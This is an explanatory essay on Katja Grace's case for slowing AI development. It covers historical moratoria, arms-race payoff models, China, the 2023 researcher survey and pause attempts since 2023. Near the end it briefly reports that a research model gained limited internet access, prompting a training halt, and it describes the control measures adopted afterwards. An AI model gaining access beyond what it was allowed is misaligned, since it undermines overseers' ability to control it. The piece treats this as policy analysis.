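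Grace's most detailed example on Hear This Idea was the 1970s Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Some biologists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues realised that the altered bacteria might spread from person to person and called for a moratorium, which held even though many scientists opposed it. At the conference, scientists then sorted experiments by danger and set rules for each class. One rule stopped researchers from sucking samples into a tube by mouth, and Grace recalled that the most dangerous class of experiments was banned.

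Asilomar is a good precedent for halting one kind of work until there are rules for it, but a weaker one for AI in 2026, because the biologists weren't yet selling a product. Grace said that slowing a technology is probably much easier before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it the next year. She also wasn't sure how dangerous the halted experiments were, so it is unclear whether the moratorium prevented a disaster.

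Another of her examples shows that caution can do harm. By Grace's account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. One regulator can evidently hold back a valuable technology for decades, though in this case it probably shouldn't have.

### Persuading the people who build AI

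Grace argues that people can broadly refrain from something without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, she argues, accurate information could produce much of the restraint. Stigma could add to it, and governments with similar interests could pass similar rules without negotiating.

Grace thought persuading people was easier than her colleagues assumed. The typical researcher in her surveys already gave extinction a 5% to 10% chance, and strangers such as taxi drivers and a make-up artist had readily discussed the danger with her. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for this.

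That guess looks doubtful now. In a 2023 TIME article, Grace noted that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had just signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their companies continued to build AI. *An easy coordination problem* asks why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who all say the danger is huge, can't agree on a pause and take the idea to China's leader.

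One reply was that most of these men depend on others for their power and may keep it only while their companies make progress. If so, the people who could replace a chief executive or withdraw their money would also need persuading. Another reply was that a company may think its own methods are probably safe and its rivals' aren't. Such a company can take the danger seriously and still want to develop advanced AI first.

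### Whether AI development is an arms race

In a classic arms race, each country does better by building weapons whatever the other does, so both pay for weapons and neither gains. In Grace's version, weapons cost one unit, and a country that builds them alone takes ten units from the other. She then added a 50% chance that both lose ten units in a disaster if either country builds.

Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, worse than the 0 that each side gets if neither builds. But if the other side builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, so it matters a great deal whether they can talk.

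Real developers also choose how fast to go. In the invented example below, the winner gets 10 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case both developers get 0. A fast developer always beats a slow one, and two developers going at the same speed are equally likely to win.

| This developer | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe (invented) | Expected payoff if second place is worth 8 (invented) | Expected payoff if second place is worth 0 (invented) |
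|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 5% | 8.55 | 4.75 |
| Fast | Slow | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Slow | Fast | 20% | 6.4 | 0 |
| Fast | Fast | 40% | 5.4 | 3 |

If second place is worth 8, a selfish developer does better by going slowly whatever its rival does. It gets 8.55 instead of 8 against a slow rival, and 6.4 instead of 5.4 against a fast one. If second place is worth nothing, it does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so the two developers each get 3 instead of the 4.75 they would get if both went slowly.

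Going fast is also the better choice if second place is worth 8 but AI is fairly safe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if neither developer goes fast, 2% if one does and 3% if both do. Against a slow rival, a developer gets 9.8 by going fast and 8.91 by going slow. Against a fast rival, the payoffs are 8.73 and 7.84. Two people can therefore accept Grace's reasoning and still disagree about racing because they differ over whether to fear AI or the rival more.

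The table shows only the developers' payoffs. Grace wrote in TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a lot to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. The public would also suffer in a catastrophe but has little stake in who wins, so it can have good reason to want both companies to go slowly even when hurrying is in each company's interest.

Grace also built a more detailed model, which gave a surprising result when AI that nobody had aligned had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spent nothing on safety. A developer's best choice was still to put everything into safety, even though this cut its own chance of winning from 50% to zero, because the rival's AI got half the benefit of the safety work. That is a generous assumption about a rival that doesn't invest in safety itself. Grace said that her models probably weren't very good,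 and claimed only that the right speed depends on many uncertain numbers. That uncertainty is a problem for anyone who is sure whether developers should race, whichever side they take.

Companies plainly are racing, which makes her argument hard to get across. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answered that people can race without having good reason to. She imagined cities hurrying to bring in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

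The image is an effective reply to a company that uses the race to justify endangering everyone else. It is less useful against a rival that has misjudged the danger, because a mistaken rival can cause a catastrophe as easily as a rational one. Grace had accepted in 2022 that holding back may not make sense against such a rival, and that restraint works better when both sides communicate.

### China, careful companies and the cost of waiting

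People usually have China in mind as the rival. Grace argued that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in a great position to propose that both slow down, and somebody could tell the relevant people there. On the Hear This Idea podcast, she also made what she called a wild proposal, that America slow down a lot on its own. She reasoned that offering to hold back if China does implies that racing is attractive, while stopping without a deal would show that Americans really believed in the danger, because they would be making a sacrifice.

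Chinese leaders might take it that way, or they might see a blunder they could exploit. Nobody knows which, and America could lose its lead by finding out.

Alexander later defended safety rules, a less expensive form of caution than a pause. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, summarizes his argument that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, while safety rules would add at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. This is a good answer to people who say that any safety rule would let China win the race, but it doesn't support a pause, which would delay work by months instead of adding a small percentage to the budget.

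A similar worry is that calls for restraint may persuade only conscientious companies and let reckless ones catch up. Some people therefore want a careful company to build a long lead, so that it can stop just before AI becomes dangerous without being overtaken. Grace told Hear This Idea that she doubted a company on the verge of enormous power would choose the right moment to stop, or stop for long. She thought a six-month pause now could well be longer than any pause a leading company would take then. She added that good intentions don't help much if the careful company doesn't know how to make its AI safe either.

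If AI would cure diseases, slowing its progress would also delay those cures. Grace replied that existing methods could already do a lot for medicine, and that researchers could concentrate on medical systems. But some people would presumably still die waiting for more advanced AI.

If advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would mean losing the roughly 60 million people who die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Even then, the delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Whether it would depends on how people used the year. Grace expected progress in safety research and noted that politics and public opinion can change quickly, as opinion did in February 2020, when Covid was spreading.

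She was less sure how to answer the objection that a pause could end in a sudden jump. She told Hear This Idea that if labs stopped training new models while chips kept improving, they might only hide progress for a while, and she agreed that this could make things worse. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, the first model after a six-month pause could use about 1.4 times as much as the last one before it. After a five-year pause, it could use 32 times as much. A long pause would therefore need limits on chips as well, which labs can't impose by agreeing to stop training.

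### What AI researchers wanted in 2023

In the 2023 survey, Grace's team asked AI researchers which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose a much slower pace.

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing to a rival shouldn't explain why so many preferred to go faster. Many researchers evidently saw a real risk of extinction and still didn't want a slowdown. That makes it hard to claim that the profession wants a long pause, though "current" speed in the question meant the speed in 2023.

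### Attempts to pause since 2023

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Grace signed it. She told Hear This Idea that even if the letter failed, the attention would help the next attempt, and that a short pause would probably make a longer one more likely.

More than 30,000 people signed, but no such pause followed. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), by March 2026 people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. The letter showed that many people would publicly support a pause, but their support wasn't enough to stop the labs. Without that short pause, the letter couldn't test Grace's idea that short pauses lead to longer ones.

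In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the statement's organisers criticised the company for this. The decision supports Grace's doubts about relying on a careful company to stop at the right moment, since a company can withdraw a promise that only it enforces. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse to join a pause that also bound its rivals, which is the kind needed in the table's arms-race column.

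OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A leading developer can therefore interrupt its most valuable work for safety reasons without waiting for a treaty. But the halt lasted less than two weeks and was a response to a specific failure at one company, so it is little evidence of whether competitors could agree to stop for months over a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

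Grace argued in 2023 that pausing early would give people practice and put systems in place for later pauses. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Those changes should make another stop easier, but they don't commit OpenAI to one.
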